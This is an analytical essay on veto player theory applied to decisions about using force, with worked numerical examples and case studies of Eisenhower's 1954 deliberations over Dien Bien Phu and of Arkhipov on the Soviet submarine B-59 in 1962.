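The absorption rule in Tsebelis's 1995 article covered only institutions with identical membership, such as two chambers with the same party composition, which count as one veto player. He later extended it to any veto player whose ideal policy lies in the Pareto set of the others, which is the set of policies that can't be changed without making at least one of those players worse off. On a single scale, this set is the range between their two most extreme ideal policies.

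Removing C's veto widens the winset to the range from 2 to 6. Adding copies of A doesn't change the winset, because each copy accepts exactly what A accepts. Many copies of one AI model with the same preferences would likewise count as a single veto player. Tsebelis (2002) therefore warns in *Veto Players* that simply counting vetoes can mislead.

| Status quo | Who has a veto | Policies that all of them prefer |
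|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B and C | Between 2 and 4 |
| 2 | A and C | Between 2 and 4 |
| 2 | A and B | Between 2 and 6 |
| 2 | A, several copies of A, B and C | Between 2 and 4 |
| 8 | A, B and C | None |
| 8 | B and C | Between 0 and 8 |

### How the same vetoes can keep a war going

The last two rows of the table start from a war already under way, at 8. B and C would like to cut the force by half or more, but A will accept only policies between 8 and 10. No policy satisfies all three, so the winset is empty and the war goes on at 8. A's veto had no effect when the status quo was 2 and C's veto restrained policy, but at 8 it is the only veto that keeps the war going.

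The general result for a single scale is short. Let *s* be the status quo, *m* the lowest ideal among the veto players and *M* the highest. The winset is then

- the policies between s and 2m − s, if s is below m;
- empty, if s lies anywhere from m to M;
- the policies between 2M − s and s, if s is above M.

If the officials' ideal policies are at 3, 4 and 9, they cannot agree to change any policy that lies anywhere from 3 through 9. Vetoes therefore protect the existing policy, whether it is moderate or extreme. Tsebelis takes no side on whether such stability is good, because whether people want it depends on whether they like the status quo.

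The best evidence for this comes from public finance. Tsebelis expected many veto players to preserve whatever pattern of deficits a country already had, whereas some economists had argued that they cause deficits because each demands a share of the spending. He pointed to Italy, which kept its high deficits, and Switzerland, which kept its low ones. He also cited Daniel Treisman's study of inflation in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Federal states have more veto players, and inflation tended to stay low in the rich ones and high in the developing ones. Decisions about war are very different from decisions about budgets, but the logic of vetoes is the same in both.

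If a leader can act alone but needs others' agreement to reverse what he has done, their vetoes therefore protect his action. American agencies seem to understand this. Napolio (2025), in *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems*, studied dozens of agencies over 24 years and found that they make policy jointly when doing so helps them trigger vetoes in Congress against attempts at oversight.

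Truman's order of 10 August 1945 made a pause in the atomic bombing of Japan the existing policy. A veto over policy changes would then have protected the pause, whereas before the order it would have protected the bombing.

### Several issues, majority votes and the power to propose

Officials usually decide more than one issue at once. Suppose these three also set the level of military aid to local allies, again from 0 to 10. If the status quo and all three ideals are at 5 for aid, A and C still absorb B. But if B wants 7, his ideal no longer lies on the line between theirs, and his veto matters again. For example, if force is at 2 and aid is at 5, B would reject a plan to raise force to 3 and cut aid to 4.2, which A and C would both accept.

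Adding a second issue can also let officials scale back a war when they cannot agree to cut force alone. Suppose that force is at 8 and aid at 2, while all three officials want aid at 5. They would all prefer a package that cut force to 6 and raised aid to 5. Even the hawk would prefer it, because he values the added aid slightly more than the force he gives up.

Majority voting has a larger effect. If A, B and C form a committee in which any two can decide, none of them has a veto, and the committee as a whole becomes one collective veto player. If the status quo is 2, A and B can raise force to almost 6, whereas unanimity allowed less than 4. If the status quo is 8, B and C can cut force almost to 0. Majority rule makes it easier both to start a war and to end one. Tsebelis describes a similar change in the European Union, where unanimity had given every government a veto. In 1987 member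 states began making many decisions by qualified majority, which is larger than a simple majority, and within five years they passed hundreds of laws that completed the single market.

With several issues, a majority's preferences can go in circles, so that one majority prefers X to Y, another Y to Z and a third Z to X. Tsebelis deals with this by treating a large body as roughly a single person at its centre. He uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of members on or to each side of it. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is at distance *d* from the status quo, every policy that a majority prefers lies within

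d + 2r

of that centre. A single person has an *r* of zero. A body whose members disagree in many directions tends to have a larger yolk, so it may accept changes that a united body would refuse. A legislature with a veto over war is therefore a firmer obstacle when its members think alike, provided that they are against the war. Requiring more than a simple majority shrinks the winset again, sometimes to nothing.

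The winset shows which policies are possible but not which one the government will choose. That depends on the agenda setter, the player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. At a status quo of 2, A would propose a policy just under 4, while C would propose 3. The tribunes of ancient Rome, by contrast, could veto what others did but had no share in executive power, and Tsebelis quotes Livy's remark that this made them objects of contempt.

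The agenda setter gains when doing nothing becomes less attractive. If the status quo were 0, C would be three points from his ideal and would accept anything up to 6, so A could get almost 6 from him. A hawk can thus get a dove to accept more force when the status quo is a policy the dove finds too weak. The status quo here means what will happen if nobody agrees, which need not be the previous day's policy, so Tsebelis says "default outcome" would be the more accurate term.

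### One veto player in October 1962

By these rules, President Kennedy was the only veto player in the American decision to use force in October 1962, because his advisers could influence the decision but not block it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Kennedy ordered the blockade without asking it for a vote. Tsebelis allows for this, noting that a country with many veto players may have only one in an area where it needs quick decisions, and that American presidents have significant powers over the armed forces even though Congress has the upper hand in legislation.

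When there is only one veto player, he can choose his ideal policy, and policy changes whenever his preferences do. That matches Kennedy's turn from an air strike to a blockade, but it does not explain why he changed his mind. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that arguments about veto players take preferences as given and explain only how institutions turn them into policy. Any influence the ExComm had came from changing what Kennedy wanted, so the theory explains little of its role in the crisis.

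The theory is more useful for asking what would have happened if ExComm members had held vetoes. On 16 October, one firm opponent could have prevented an air strike. But if the others had insisted on attacking and rejected anything milder, Washington might not have responded at all while the missiles became operational. Inaction would have become a worse outcome each day, and the doves might have accepted more force to avoid it.

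On 27 October, vetoes could have made matters more dangerous. Kennedy called off the reprisal for the lost U-2, which was already agreed policy. If changing that policy had required everyone's consent, one hawk could have insisted on bombing. The private assurance about the Jupiters would also have needed the consent of men Kennedy did not tell about it.

The result depends on how the rule is written. If every member had to approve each use of force at the time, a single dove could have stopped the reprisal. A rule meant to restrain a government has to make inaction the default, but a standing order to retaliate makes force the default.

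### Who has a veto, and what they want

Anyone who applies the theory has to decide who the veto players are and what each of them wants. Ganghof argued that researchers who decide this loosely can make the theory fit almost any outcome. He gives the example of pension reform in Britain, where the government is normally a single veto player. When the government made concessions on its plan, the political scientist Giuliano Bonoli explained them by splitting the executive into several players. A historian could similarly call McNamara a veto player in the ExComm because the air strike he opposed did not take place, but that explanation would be circular.

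Preferences present the same danger, because researchers cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from behaviour, often the very behaviour they are trying to explain.

Ganghof also distinguishes between wanting an outcome and wanting a policy. In Germany, both the parties and the judges of the Constitutional Court accept the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. But the parties have to think about budgets and voters, so they write tax laws that depart from this principle, and the court has become an important veto player on taxation. Tsebelis had expected the parties to absorb the court, since they choose judges whose views they know.

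Kennedy and LeMay differed in the same way, though both wanted to keep Berlin. A president who appoints a secretary of defense with the same aims as his own may therefore find that the secretary would still refuse a particular strike. In that case, the secretary's veto would provide some restraint, though less than if his views were independent of the president's.

The theory also assumes that preferences stay fixed while the players decide, but a shock can change them. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, many other governments followed. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player made smaller cuts. Ganghof objects that left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand also cut taxes on high incomes, although they did not generally favour such cuts, and Australia had a second veto player in its Senate. He thinks ministers had changed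 their beliefs about the effects of high tax rates. The discovery of the missiles was a similar shock for the ExComm, and a model that fixed Bundy's preference on any one day of that week would have been wrong about him on other days.

In his main test of the theory, Tsebelis studied labour laws in European countries and found that governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. According to Ganghof, the most divided government passed only about one law fewer than a single-party one, and the relationship would not be statistically significant without four exceptional governments. Ganghof also doubts that the test could have refuted the theory, because Tsebelis had to estimate the parties' preferences from experts' general left-right scores. Most readers would probably have blamed those scores for a contrary result.

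Tsebelis had answered some of this before Ganghof wrote. He accepted that an army, or an individual in a sensitive post, can act as a veto player without any formal right, and he mentioned a Senate committee chairman who had blocked policies and nominations by two presidents. He left such people out of his comparisons because he assumed the exceptions would cancel out over many issues and years, but he said that a case study must identify every relevant veto player. This defence is reasonable for research on labour law but less helpful for a missile crisis, because exceptions cannot cancel out in a single case.

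Tsebelis agreed that predicting a policy requires knowing what the players want and where the status quo lies. But his theory mostly predicts how far policy can move, which takes less information than predicting where it will end up. He also pointed to other researchers' work on budgets, taxes and inflation that supported his expectations. Ganghof accepts that most studies are broadly consistent with the theory's basic propositions, but questions whether they confirm anything beyond the common-sense claim that people with a veto use it to get what they want.

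### Vetoes that nobody uses

People with a veto often do not use it. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, studied 48 contested proposals that the European Commission had put to the governments of the 15 member states. Their model, which used experts' estimates of what each government wanted, predicted that 176 of 720 votes would be against the proposals. Governments cast 14 votes against, and all 48 proposals passed. The model predicted 47 votes against the proposals that required unanimity, where one vote against would have blocked a proposal, but governments cast none.

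Other researchers had attributed this agreement to a norm of consensus. König and Junge thought strategy explained it better. The Commission tended to propose changes in a direction most governments already favoured, and governments could trade, accepting a proposal they disliked in return for support on another. When König and Junge linked even a few proposals from the same policy field in their model, predicted agreement rose quickly. This shows that such trades would have been worthwhile, though they simulated the trades and did not observe governments making them.

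Tsebelis deliberately leaves out such trades of favours across issues. If players can make them, he argues, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to them and systematic analysis becomes impossible. This keeps the theory manageable, but it also excludes one way a veto over war could fail, since a minister might drop his objection in return for something he wanted more.

Ganghof proposed a "sacrifice ratio" to measure how readily veto players give way. It is the greatest distance a player will accept between a policy and his ideal, divided by the distance between his ideal and the status quo. In the standard theory the ratio is one. An opposition party may have a lower ratio, because voters will credit the government for anything the two achieve together. If C's ratio were 0.6, he would accept only policies between 2.4 and 3.6. A junior coalition partner that wants to stay in office may have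 a ratio above one. If C's ratio were 1.5, he would let force rise to 4.5.

How much a veto restrains a government depends on more than formal power. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) compared 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015 and argued that institutions with equal veto power differ systematically in how far they constrain governments. Tsebelis had noticed something similar in coalitions with more parties than they needed for a majority. He writes that a party that disagrees with a policy but gives way to avoid a crisis is not a veto player on that policy. This is consistent with his definition, but an observer may not know whether a reluctant partner has a veto until the partner uses it or gives way.

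A veto can also restrain a government without anyone using it. A leader who expects a partner to refuse may never propose a war, just as the Commission avoids proposals that would divide the governments. The records will then contain no refusal, so a historian who wants to credit the veto needs evidence that the leader wanted the war and dropped it because he expected his partner to refuse.

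## Vetoes over the use of force: Indochina in 1954 and the statistical studies

In the spring of 1954, President Eisenhower considered bombing the army besieging a French garrison in Vietnam. He told his advisers that Congress would almost certainly refuse to approve an American attack, and he did not order one. Historians still disagree about whether Congress stopped him or gave him an excuse not to attack.

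### The proposed air strike

France was fighting to keep Indochina (Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) against the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement. By January 1954 American aid covered almost 80 per cent of French military spending there, according to Anderson's *Eisenhower and Vietnam*. French paratroopers had occupied Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley near Laos, and the Viet Minh had surrounded them with heavy guns that the French commander thought nobody could place in those mountains. The Viet Minh attacked on 13 March. By the next day their shelling had made the airstrip unusable, and the garrison came to depend on parachute drops.

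A week later General Paul Ely, the French chief of staff, came to Washington. He and Admiral Radford, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed Operation Vulture, a plan for American carrier aircraft and B-29 bombers to attack the Viet Minh positions at night. According to *Indochina and the Domino Theory*, a chapter of the book *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), the two men may have misunderstood each other. Ely later claimed that Radford had promised to get Eisenhower's approval. Radford claimed he had meant only that 350 aircraft could be over the valley within two days if somebody approved the plan. They had no interpreter, and neither spoke the other's language fluently.

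On 31 March Radford asked the four service chiefs whether they should recommend offering the French an air strike. All four said no. Ridgway (1954), in *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army (Ridgway)*, called his own answer "emphatic and immediate". He thought the outcome of the battle would not decide the war, and that the United States would take on a liability out of proportion to the little it could achieve there. He also thought a strike would greatly increase the risk of general war, and that the country should prepare for one first. He objected to the question too, because he thought the chiefs should not advocate a foreign policy unless the president or the secretary of defense asked for their advice.

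Two days later the chiefs were less united. Radford now asked what they would advise if France requested help. Twining (1954), in *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Air Force (Twining)*, said yes, provided that France accepted American command of the air and naval forces and American leadership in training troops. Shepherd (1954), in *Memorandum by the Commandant of the United States Marine Corps (Shepherd)*, expected no significant results from improvised bombing of guerrillas and called it "an unprofitable adventure". None of these men had a veto, but Radford could not tell the president that the armed forces wanted the strike.

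Eisenhower sometimes opposed intervention and sometimes considered it. In January he told the NSC that he was bitterly opposed to replacing the French with American troops, since the war would "absorb our troops by divisions". Later in the same meeting he mused about lending unmarked planes to a few adventurous pilots. In March he told his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that he did not wholly exclude a single strike if it was almost certain to be decisive. The State Department record shows that on 25 March he asked for a study of how far the United States should go in using ground forces to save Indochina.

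### The meeting of 3 April

Eisenhower took Congress seriously even over small steps. In February he had said he needed to consult its leaders before sending 200 aircraft mechanics, according to an editors' note to the records of meetings with legislators kept by Minnich (1954), a White House staff secretary.

On 2 April Dulles showed Eisenhower a draft resolution that would let the president use air and naval forces in Southeast Asia until June 1955. Dulles noted in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* that Eisenhower thought the draft desirable but wanted to hear congressional leaders' views before showing them any text. Dulles saw the resolution mainly as a deterrent and a way to help recruit allies, but he suspected that Radford wanted it for an immediate strike. Radford replied that the battle would be decided within hours and that he had "nothing specific now in mind".

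He was wrong about the battle, which lasted another five weeks. But his answer means that the air strike's chief advocate was no longer asking for it the day before Congress supposedly prevented it.

Dulles and Radford met eight congressional leaders the next day. William Knowland, the Senate majority leader, at first supported the resolution, but after discussion all eight agreed that Congress should do nothing until Dulles had obtained political and material commitments from allies. A memorandum of the meeting, quoted in Van Bruaene's *A Crisis of Authority* (2026), records that they wanted "no more Koreas" in which Americans supplied 90 per cent of the manpower. Dulles and Radford said that they were not planning to send ground troops. The leaders answered that once the United States had committed any forces, ground troops would inevitably follow.

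The conditions for intervention changed with each telling, and it is not always clear who had set them.

| Date | Occasion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Congressional leaders meet Dulles and Radford | Political and material commitments from allies |
| 4 April | Eisenhower meets advisers at the White House | Joint action with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and, if possible, Asian states; France keeps fighting; independence for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia |
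| 6 April | Dulles reports to the NSC | A coalition; faster independence; France keeps its forces in the war |
| 5 May | Dulles describes the April meeting to members of Congress | Independence, stronger local forces and a good military plan; Britain, Australia and New Zealand join |
| 11 May | Dulles sends terms to France | A formal invitation, complete independence, a role for the United Nations, allied participation, continued French fighting and an agreed command |

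Some of the conditions that Dulles attributed to Congress may have been the administration's own. He told the NSC that his three conditions had "clearly emerged" from his talks with congressional leaders, but the quoted passages of the memorandum contain only the demand for allies. The other two conditions match what Eisenhower had told his advisers on 4 April. In the State Department's *Record of the Secretary of State's Briefing for Members of Congress* (1954), Dulles instead traced several of the conditions to terms the administration had set earlier for its aid to France. Van Bruaene treats that later list as what Congress demanded on 3 April, which probably gives the legislators too much credit for it.

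### Eisenhower's answer, and Britain's

Late on 4 April the French prime minister, Joseph Laniel, told the American ambassador Douglas Dillon (who later sat on the ExComm) that only immediate intervention by carrier aircraft could save the garrison. Eisenhower refused by telephone the next day, saying that a strike without some arrangement for getting the support of Congress would be "completely unconstitutional and indefensible".

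The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 192d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954) records that when the NSC took up the question on 6 April, Eisenhower said "with great emphasis" that there was no possibility whatever of intervening alone. He said the administration would have to take such a plan to Congress and "fight for it like dogs", with very little hope of success. Vice President Richard Nixon disagreed, saying that Congress would do what the council thought necessary and pointing out how easily it had accepted the technicians. Eisenhower proposed only that they ask Congress for more technicians.

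Eisenhower had other reasons for caution at that meeting. The intelligence agencies agreed that an American intervention strong enough to defeat the Viet Minh might bring China into the war, and disagreed only about whether the chance was above or below one half. Eisenhower also said that the United States could not replace France as the colonial power. But when his treasury secretary, George Humphrey, worried about policing the whole world, Eisenhower answered that Indochina was the first in a row of dominoes. The council postponed the decision on intervention, ordered military planning for it and told Dulles to build a coalition.

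Dulles flew to London and then Paris. On 13 April he and Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, announced they were ready to examine a collective defence of Southeast Asia. Dulles called a meeting of ambassadors for 20 April to begin work, but Eden told his ambassador not to attend. Dulles tried again in Paris a few days later. The French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, had resisted a coalition but now said he would accept one if it brought a massive American air strike. Eden went home to consult the cabinet, which decided against joining.

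Dulles told members of Congress that the British were almost in a panic about the hydrogen bomb, that India had put pressure on them, and that they rated the risk of Chinese intervention and global war much higher than Washington did. He was angry with Eden by then, so his account of British motives is probably ungenerous. *Indochina and the Domino Theory* also reports that the British feared a wider war, and adds that Churchill and Eden did not believe the domino theory and preferred to see what the Geneva peace conference could achieve.

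*The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Dulles, 1954), an August summary of the crisis, records the answer Dulles sent Bidault on 24 April. An attack needed approval from Congress, which Dulles did not think he could get without allies. Having just consulted Radford on the military side, he added that, on military advice, even a massive air attack might not lift the siege of Dien Bien Phu. The base fell on 7 May. In June, Australia and New Zealand declined to join, and in July France accepted a ceasefire.

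The congressional leaders had turned allied governments into veto players. The Constitution gave Britain no say over American forces, but once Congress would agree only to a joint operation, Britain could prevent it by refusing to take part. France could also prevent it by declining to invite a coalition or to grant Indochina independence.

### Blocked, or looking for a way out

The journalist Chalmers Roberts called 3 April "the day we didn't go to war". In his version, Eisenhower wanted to intervene, and the congressional leaders at that day's meeting prevented it by insisting on allies. Most historians have since rejected this account. Some argue that Eisenhower had decided against intervening before the meeting, others that he set conditions because he expected that they would not be met. Van Bruaene takes the second view and argues that Eisenhower used Congress as a shield for a decision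 he had already made. A third group thinks he would have gone to war if his conditions had been met.

A leader who does not want to act can ask permission from someone he expects to refuse. If that person refuses, the public record looks the same as if the leader had wanted to act and been stopped. An invited veto restrains nobody, though it may protect the leader from blame. The 1954 case is even harder to judge because Eisenhower may have been able to choose whether to treat Congress as a veto player. Truman had gone to war in Korea without a formal declaration, and Kennedy would later order the blockade of Cuba without a vote.

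The most important evidence here is what Eisenhower wanted before 3 April, and it counts strongly against Roberts. As early as January he asked why the French would not take the war to the United Nations, which might lead to a coalition like the one in Korea. In late March he listed possible allies and said that Congress would have to be "in on any move". If he would have insisted on allies anyway, the congressional demand for them was a real veto that added no further obstacle, like the extra copies of official A in the worked example.

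It does not show that he hoped the conditions would fail. Good evidence of that would be a private remark from before the meeting in which he predicted a refusal and welcomed it. Historians have found no notes of the two meetings he held about Indochina on 20 and 21 March. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Debate over Intervention at Dien Bien Phu* says that if Eisenhower and Dulles knew which outcome they wanted, they left little evidence of it.

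Eisenhower and Dulles's later behaviour is more informative, and suggests they wanted their conditions to be met. A leader who wants his conditions to fail has little reason to try to meet them, or to relax them when one proves impossible. Eisenhower wrote to Churchill comparing the crisis to the failure to stop Hitler. When Bidault dropped his objection to a coalition, Dulles went straight to Eden. When Britain refused, Dulles tried to proceed with Australia and New Zealand. The longer list of conditions in May suggests the opposite, since each addition made agreement harder, but by then Dien Bien Phu had fallen and the Americans were discussing a larger and longer commitment.

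Some of this effort may have been a bluff meant for the Communist side at Geneva. On 26 April a Republican leader, Charles Halleck, complained that talk of sending American soldiers had hurt the party. According to Nixon's diary, in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Eisenhower replied that it was important not to show weakness or let the Russians think the United States might not resist. Such a threat could be useful whether or not Eisenhower meant to carry it out. Dulles also saw his coalition as a possible way to avoid intervention. He told the NSC on 6 April that building up strength in the region might make military intervention unnecessary, and the State Department record of a discussion with Eisenhower in May describes Dulles's original aim in the same way.

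Anderson doubts that Eisenhower was as cautious as some biographers think, because Eisenhower's private remarks show that he was determined to resist Communist success anywhere, and he authorised coups in Iran and Guatemala. Neither coup needed a vote in Congress. He may have authorised them because no one could veto them, but a coup was also a far smaller undertaking than a war with China.

The most convincing account is that Eisenhower meant his conditions. He would not attack alone, partly because he expected Congress to refuse and partly for reasons of his own, so Congress was only partly responsible for the absence of a unilateral strike. He might well have joined a coalition. According to *Indochina and the Domino Theory*, the United States would likely have intervened if the conditions had been met. If so, Britain's refusal helped prevent intervention. But France wanted an air strike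 to improve its position at Geneva, not an international war on American terms, so it might have rejected the coalition even if Britain had agreed.

### What comparisons of many disputes can add

Political scientists have tried to reduce the uncertainty of single cases by comparing many disputes. In *Domestic Structure, Decisional Constraints, and War*, Morgan and Campbell (1991) examined which international disputes since 1816 escalated to war. They measured each leader's constraints by looking at how the country chose its leader, whether it had political competition, and how far others shared the power to decide. Disputes were less likely to escalate when leaders were more constrained among major powers, but not among minor ones.

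Reiter and Tillman (2002), in *Public, Legislative, and Executive Constraints on the Democratic Initiation of Conflict*, compared democracies to see which started disputes. Their clearest result, which concerned voters rather than vetoes, was that democracies where more of the population took part in elections were less likely to start one.

Vetoes that nobody has to use are hard to count. Eisenhower never sent Congress his resolution, so Congress cast no vote against it in 1954. Such vetoes can also distort a study of escalation. Suppose an unconstrained government enters 20 disputes and five become wars, a rate of 25 per cent. A constrained government stays out of any dispute its legislature would not support, so it enters only eight, and four become wars. Its rate of escalation is 50 per cent, although it has fought fewer wars. A researcher who studied only disputes already under way would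 conclude that constraints make war more likely.

Strong legislatures are also found mostly in democracies, which tend to have free newspapers, competitive elections and democratic allies. If such states start fewer conflicts, any of these could be the reason. Comparing democracies with each other only partly solves this problem. The congressional leaders of 1954 had the same constitutional powers as those of 1950, but they had lived through the Korean War.

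Partners can also make force easier to use. Eisenhower told the NSC that a regional grouping would bring support from the American public and allied governments, and Dulles believed that Congress would probably approve a joint operation. The demand for allies therefore blocked unilateral intervention but made joint intervention easier to approve. In September 1954 Dulles signed the treaty creating the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. Anderson explains that he did so partly to make joint military action acceptable to Congress. Ten years later the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave President Lyndon Johnson congressional support for force in Vietnam, cited American obligations under that treaty. Australia, New Zealand, Thailand and the Philippines all sent help to Johnson's war. A statistical study that treats every coalition partner as equally restraining will average such cases with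 those in which a partner refused.

Domestic constraints seem to make some states less likely to start or escalate ordinary disputes, but the effect depends on the kind of state, the kind of constraint and what the researcher counts.

These methods can say very little about the most extreme acts, because there are almost none to compare. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Suppose that researchers found 50 crises in which a leader needed someone's consent to use one, and 50 in which he did not, with no use in either group. The observed difference would be zero. If the true chance of use in each crisis were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent crises would be

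(1 − p)⁵⁰

This is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 6 per cent. The record would be compatible with a risk close to zero in one group and one in twenty in the other, which is a very large difference over many crises.

Governments also consider such acts in smaller groups. On 29 April 1954 Eisenhower told reporters that the country would enter a war only through the constitutional process, which involved a declaration by Congress (Eisenhower 1954, *The President's News Conference*). That same day the NSC's planning staff discussed whether one atomic bomb dropped on Viet Minh reserves would be decisive, and whether the United States could lend one to France. The next morning Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, took these questions to Eisenhower and Nixon. A data set of international disputes would not record this conversation, in which Eisenhower doubted that the bomb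 would be effective in the jungle around Dien Bien Phu but thought that the United States might give the French "a few". He and Dulles later decided that using atomic bombs on an Asian country a second time was not realistic.

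## Consent and refusal by those who carry out orders

If Eisenhower had decided to bomb the Viet Minh in 1954, he would still have needed pilots, mechanics and commanders to do it. Congress and the British could object before he gave an order, but those carrying it out could object only afterwards, by declining, delaying or questioning it. This is called "refusal in execution" here.

A veto over a decision is usually stronger than a refusal to carry it out. A veto player can hold out for a different policy and generally has a legal right to do so. A pilot who refuses can only keep his own aircraft on the ground, and his commander can punish him and send someone else. But the people carrying out an order sometimes know something their superiors do not, such as whether the flashes in front of them are gunfire.

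### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The American sailors hunting the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. Captain Valentin Savitsky commanded one of the submarines, B-59. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the brigade that included all four, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, were also aboard.

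On 27 October American ships and aircraft dropped small explosive charges around B-59 as a signal to surface. Its batteries were nearly flat, and it surfaced that night among American destroyers.

In the popular story, told in National Geographic's *You and almost everyone you know owe your life to this man* (2016), a submarine captain could launch his nuclear torpedo only if all three senior officers aboard consented. In this account, the captain, Savitsky, wanted to launch, and Arkhipov, another of the three, stopped him. The article adds that the details are controversial, and the people closest to the event do disagree about them.

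Vadim Orlov, who commanded the radio intercept group on B-59, writes in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that the danger arose before the submarine surfaced. Explosions had gone on for about four hours, and officers were fainting from heat and bad air. Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, lost his temper and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Then he controlled himself, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a vote or a rule that required one.

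Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in a 2012 interview that the danger arose on the surface, according to a summary by the National Security Archive (2022). In his account, Savitsky and Arkhipov had climbed the conning tower, where American planes and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

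In his only known public account, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), Arkhipov also described the scene on the tower but left out his own part. He said that a searchlight had blinded Savitsky, who physically could not give orders. When Savitsky could see again, it became clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov added that a captain might instead have dived by instinct after the first burst, and that once underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at them.

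Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly* draws on accounts by two more officers from B-59, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko. According to a summary of their accounts in Peace News, Savitsky asked for the torpedo twice, first underwater and again after surfacing.

| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky called for the torpedo | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
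| Orlov | Inside B-59 | Underwater | He calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Arkhipov | On the tower | Does not say that he did | Savitsky was dazzled, then saw that the fire was missing |
| Ketov | On another submarine | On the surface | A blocked stairway, then Arkhipov |
| Leonenko | Inside B-59 | Underwater, then on the surface | He changed his mind; the second time, a blocked hatch and Arkhipov |

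Two separate scares would explain why Orlov and Ketov disagree about the time and place. But only Arkhipov left a first-hand account of the exchange on the tower. Savitsky died before the story came out, Ketov was not aboard, and Orlov and Leonenko were below. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order Orlov describes.

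Arkhipov's silence about his own role is weak evidence that he had none. He saw a newspaper article about the incident as an attack on the armed forces, and he gave his talk partly to rebut it. The commanders had also left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962, and the Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote that draft.

The witnesses may also be wrong about the shooting. Drent points out in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (2003) that the carrier aircraft usually blamed for it had no machine guns. Gary Slaughter, an American signaller on the destroyer *Cony*, remembered a different type of plane dropping incendiary devices to light its photographs. Men who had just come up from a submarine into the dark could easily have mistaken these for gunfire.

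### Consent, persuasion and luck

The evidence for a three-officer rule is poor. Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive, who interviewed Ketov, told a reporter that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch, according to a press article that the National Security Archive reproduces. But other sources give different rules:

- The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed many of the submariners, wrote that only the minister of defence could authorize use of the nuclear torpedoes, as Drent reports.
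- The National Security Archive (2012) describes oral instructions that let captains use them if an American attack holed the hull.
- On B-130, another of the four submarines, the officer in charge of the weapon told his captain that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters, according to Burr and Blanton.

None of these rules gives Arkhipov a veto. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, says the three officers had agreed among themselves to vote, but adds that Plokhy does not confirm that they did. Such an agreement would depend on the captain keeping to it.

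The claim that Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky has better support. Orlov, Ketov and Leonenko all give Arkhipov some part in changing Savitsky's mind, although in Orlov's version he was only one of two men consulted. Arkhipov had more standing than an ordinary adviser. He held the same rank as Savitsky but was on the brigade staff, and Drent describes him as sharing command of the boat. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, calls him Savitsky's superior and says he cancelled the order, in which case he may not have needed to persuade anyone.

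Arkhipov also had new information. In Peace News's version, taken from Plokhy, the American captain of the *Cony* had told Slaughter to apologize by signal lamp for the plane's behaviour. Arkhipov stayed on the tower long enough to read the message, and the apology helped to prevent a launch.

The delay in diving was luck. Without the man on the stairs, Savitsky might have been below, with the hatch shut, before anyone read the signal. In a written account that Sherwin quotes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, Ketov credits both the delay and Arkhipov's prudence. Arkhipov's presence was also partly luck, since the brigade had spread its staff officers among the four boats.

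The evidence does not establish Sherwin's conclusion that the torpedo would have been fired without Arkhipov. In Orlov's account, Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, not to fire it, and a special officer accompanied each nuclear weapon. The officer on B-59 might have asked for authorization, as the one on B-130 did. B-130's captain, Nikolai Shumkov, later said he had never meant to fire and had given the order to impress the political officer. Savitsky may also have wanted a show of defiance, though nothing in the accounts suggests he was pretending.

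The B-59 case meets the first requirement for restraint only if Savitsky meant what he said, and the third only if nobody further down the chain of command would have stopped him. Arkhipov probably reduced the risk of a launch, but there is little evidence that he did so by using a formal right to refuse.

### General Pliyev's authority in Cuba

In Cuba, the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, had 98 tactical nuclear warheads for use against an invasion force or the American base at Guantanamo. Eighty were for cruise missiles, twelve for short-range Luna rockets and six for bombers. His longer-range missiles, which the U-2 had photographed, needed codes from Moscow. According to the National Security Archive (2013), his forces could physically have used the tactical weapons without codes.

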